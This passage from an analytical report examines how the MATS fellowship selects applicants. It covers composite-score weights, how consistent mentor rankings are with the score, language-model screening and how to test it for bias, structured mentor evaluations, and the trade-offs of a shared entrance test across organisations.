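Mentors were free to ignore the composite score. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the score with the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20, and seven are negative. MATS takes this as evidence that some streams follow the score closely while others look for something else.

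That conclusion goes too far. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, and a correlation based on so few people is extremely noisy. For an unrelated pair of rankings of *n* people,

typical size of a chance correlation = 1 / √(n − 1)

Chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of 0.5 for lists of five people and 0.33 for lists of ten. Over all 25 lists, the figure expected from chance is about 0.41 and the actual figure is about 0.42, so the streams could all have had the same weak relationship with the score.

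The lists also contain only people a mentor chose, so they can't show how the mentor used the score to reject others.

There is better evidence that mentors in different areas want different people. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by research area and reports which applicant scores predicted being ranked. In interpretability, mathematics was the strongest predictor. In AI control, which aims to keep untrusted models from doing harm, the strongest were software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, applicants with higher soft-skills scores were less likely to be ranked.

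These estimates are still rough because each area had only 41 to 60 ranked applicants, but a single composite score is clearly a compromise between research areas. An applicant with excellent mathematics and poor engineering could suit interpretability very well and still miss the overall cut-off, because mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite. A separate score for each area would help, and would still be consistent across applicants.

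### The danger of copying mentors' preferences

MATS chose the weights in its composite by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* examines which weights would make the composite match mentors' choices as closely as possible.

| Attribute | Current weight | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
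| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The fitted weights raise the AUC from 0.674 to 0.710. MATS appears to have tested them on the same 480 applicants it used to fit them, so the improvement would probably be smaller with new applicants. Weighting all five attributes equally gave an AUC of 0.675, so the carefully chosen weights, at 0.674, did no better than equal ones.

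A formula can match mentors' choices more closely without selecting better applicants. Suppose mentors slightly prefer people who write like members of the community, and such people tend to get high marks for soft skills. The fitted formula would then give soft skills more weight. Applicants who write differently would be less likely to reach a mentor, which would make the programme more closed. The formula would also match mentors' choices even more closely in the next year's data, raising the AUC.

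MATS advises showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee from an AI safety organisation, but this carries the same risk. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 59 fellows in the previous cohort, adding this information to reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' later ratings. A mentor who sees both the scores and the referee information will probably count the same experience twice.

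To avoid this, MATS would have to base its weights on how well fellows do instead of on whom mentors pick. It can't do so yet for the 2026 scoring system, and the early signs are unimpressive. For example, the composite score has almost no correlation with take-home marks. MATS introduced partial central review one cohort earlier, and mentors' average ratings stayed in their previous range of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. But mentors may rate each cohort against their expectations, in which case the ratings would not show an improvement.

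Central scoring could be worthwhile even if fellows do no better than before, because applying one published standard to everyone is fairer and mentors would not have to read thousands of applications.

### Scoring by language model

The language model that scored applications for MATS also recommended to each stream whether to advance each applicant, and mentors saw these recommendations. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicants whom streams later ranked.

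That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model recommended advancing 91% of all applicants, and a random 91% would have included about 91% of those later ranked. Its stronger recommendations were more useful. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it rated "strong advance", 2.1% of those it rated "lean advance" and 0.7% of those it gave either kind of rejection. This supports using the model to remove clear mismatches, but not to choose among plausible candidates.

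A model applies the same instructions to the first application and the two-thousandth, and it has no personal ties to the applicants. It may still have learned from its training data to associate ability with certain names, universities or countries. Central scoring makes the consequences of such a bias worse. When dozens of groups review applications separately, a reader who undervalues degrees from India affects only one group's list, and the applicant may do well with another. A model with the same bias would lower the applicant's score for every stream.

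A programme can test a model for bias more easily than it can test people. It could take real applications, change only the name or the country, and have the model score both versions. A difference in the average scores would show bias. Human reviewers would notice if they saw the same application twice, but a model can score thousands of pairs, treating each version independently.

Changing the university is less clear-cut, because an employer may believe that attending a harder university is evidence of ability. The programme should therefore decide beforehand how much difference, if any, the university should make. A model that adds half a point for Stanford is applying the scoring guide correctly if the guide includes that bonus, but is biased if the guide doesn't mention universities.

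Blinding and structure also work well together here. Software can delete names, photographs and universities from applications before they reach the model, with almost no effort. The model might still identify an applicant from a well-known paper, but most applicants to a training programme don't have one. Mentors could see the full applications later, when they have only a few people to consider and more time for each.

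### Standard evaluations from mentors

The standard mentor evaluations that employers asked MATS for would apply structure to references instead of replacing them.

Structured review is hard to do well, as MATS's existing ratings show. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mentors' separate marks mostly reflected a single overall impression in all four cohorts it covered. An employer who reads that a fellow scored 9 for research execution and 9 for mission alignment therefore learns mostly that the mentor liked the fellow.

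More specific questions might help. A mentor could report who chose the research question, how many hours of supervision the fellow needed each week and what happened when the first approach failed. A mentor who likes a fellow can easily give them a high mark for independence, but would find it harder to claim that the fellow chose a question the mentor had assigned.

Employers would also have to know how generous each mentor is. Suppose one mentor's ratings average 8 and another's average 6, with the same spread. A 9 from the first mentor is then less impressive than an 8 from the second. A programme could print the mentor's average beside each rating, but each mentor would have few ratings to average. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and at that rate a typical mentor would need five cohorts to rate six people.

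Ratings may also rise once employers can see them. A mentor who wants a fellow to get a job has good reason to be lenient, as the generous ratings from economics referees suggest. A programme could limit this by having a second person mark the fellow's final work without knowing who did it.

However, two assessors may not agree. MATS already has reviewers grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme. The correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, according to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published anything. A written plan is very different from three months of work, so the mentors may be right even where the graders disagree. But an employer who trusts a single mentor's rating is relying on a judgement that nobody has yet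 confirmed with an independent measure.

A good evaluation form would probably still be an improvement on free-form references, because it takes mentors little effort and makes them all answer the same questions. It wouldn't help people who can't get a fellowship. If employers came to expect a completed form, career changers who have never had a mentor in the field could find it harder to get hired.

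Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people. Such a trial is a long work sample, and it would give more people the employers don't know a chance to show their work. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the complaint that three-month projects are too short to show who can work independently. It would also exclude many people with jobs or visa problems unless they could take part remotely and part-time.

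### A shared entrance test

Several organisations could also agree to set one test and accept each other's results, as American government agencies did with the Presidential Management Fellowship. Someone applying to ten employers with a four-hour test each would then spend four hours on tests instead of 40. A small charity that can't afford to design a good test would have one to use, and an applicant with no contacts would have a result that every member organisation understood.

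The danger is that the same mistake would follow a candidate everywhere. Suppose an able person has a 30% chance of failing any one test. If five employers set separate tests and the results are independent, the chance of failing all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

With one shared test it is 30%. The true difference is smaller because the results wouldn't be independent, as someone who freezes in exams may fail all of them. Organisations could reduce the difference further by allowing retakes and by treating a pass as one of several ways to get an interview.

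MATS's coding test didn't predict mentors' ratings. Even allowing for range restriction, it would be rash to build a field-wide exam around coding before anyone has shown that it predicts good research. The differences between research areas also suggest reporting a separate mark for each subject, so that an interpretability team could look at the mathematics mark and an operations manager could ignore it. Sackett and colleagues found that the methods that predict best are usually specific to the job, which limits how well any general test can predict performance.

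AI makes it harder to keep a shared test useful. Anthropic has used a take-home test for performance engineers since early 2024, in which candidates speed up code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have completed it, and dozens of them now work there. Hume has had to redesign the test, and warns in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that one that separates people well today may be trivial for future models. If a small field relied on one exam, applicants would gain more by cheating and a leaked question would do more damage. The organisers would probably have to supervise the exam in person, and local groups such as the one in Cape Town could host it so that applicants didn't have to fly to London or Berkeley.

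A shared test would let employers pool enough results to check whether it predicts job performance, which no single employer could do. Researchers need results for about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between test scores and later performance. The largest fellowship takes 120 people at a time, and most safety organisations have fewer than 50 staff. If ten organisations used the same test and recorded how their hires did after a year, they could find out within a few years whether it worked, and drop the parts that didn't.
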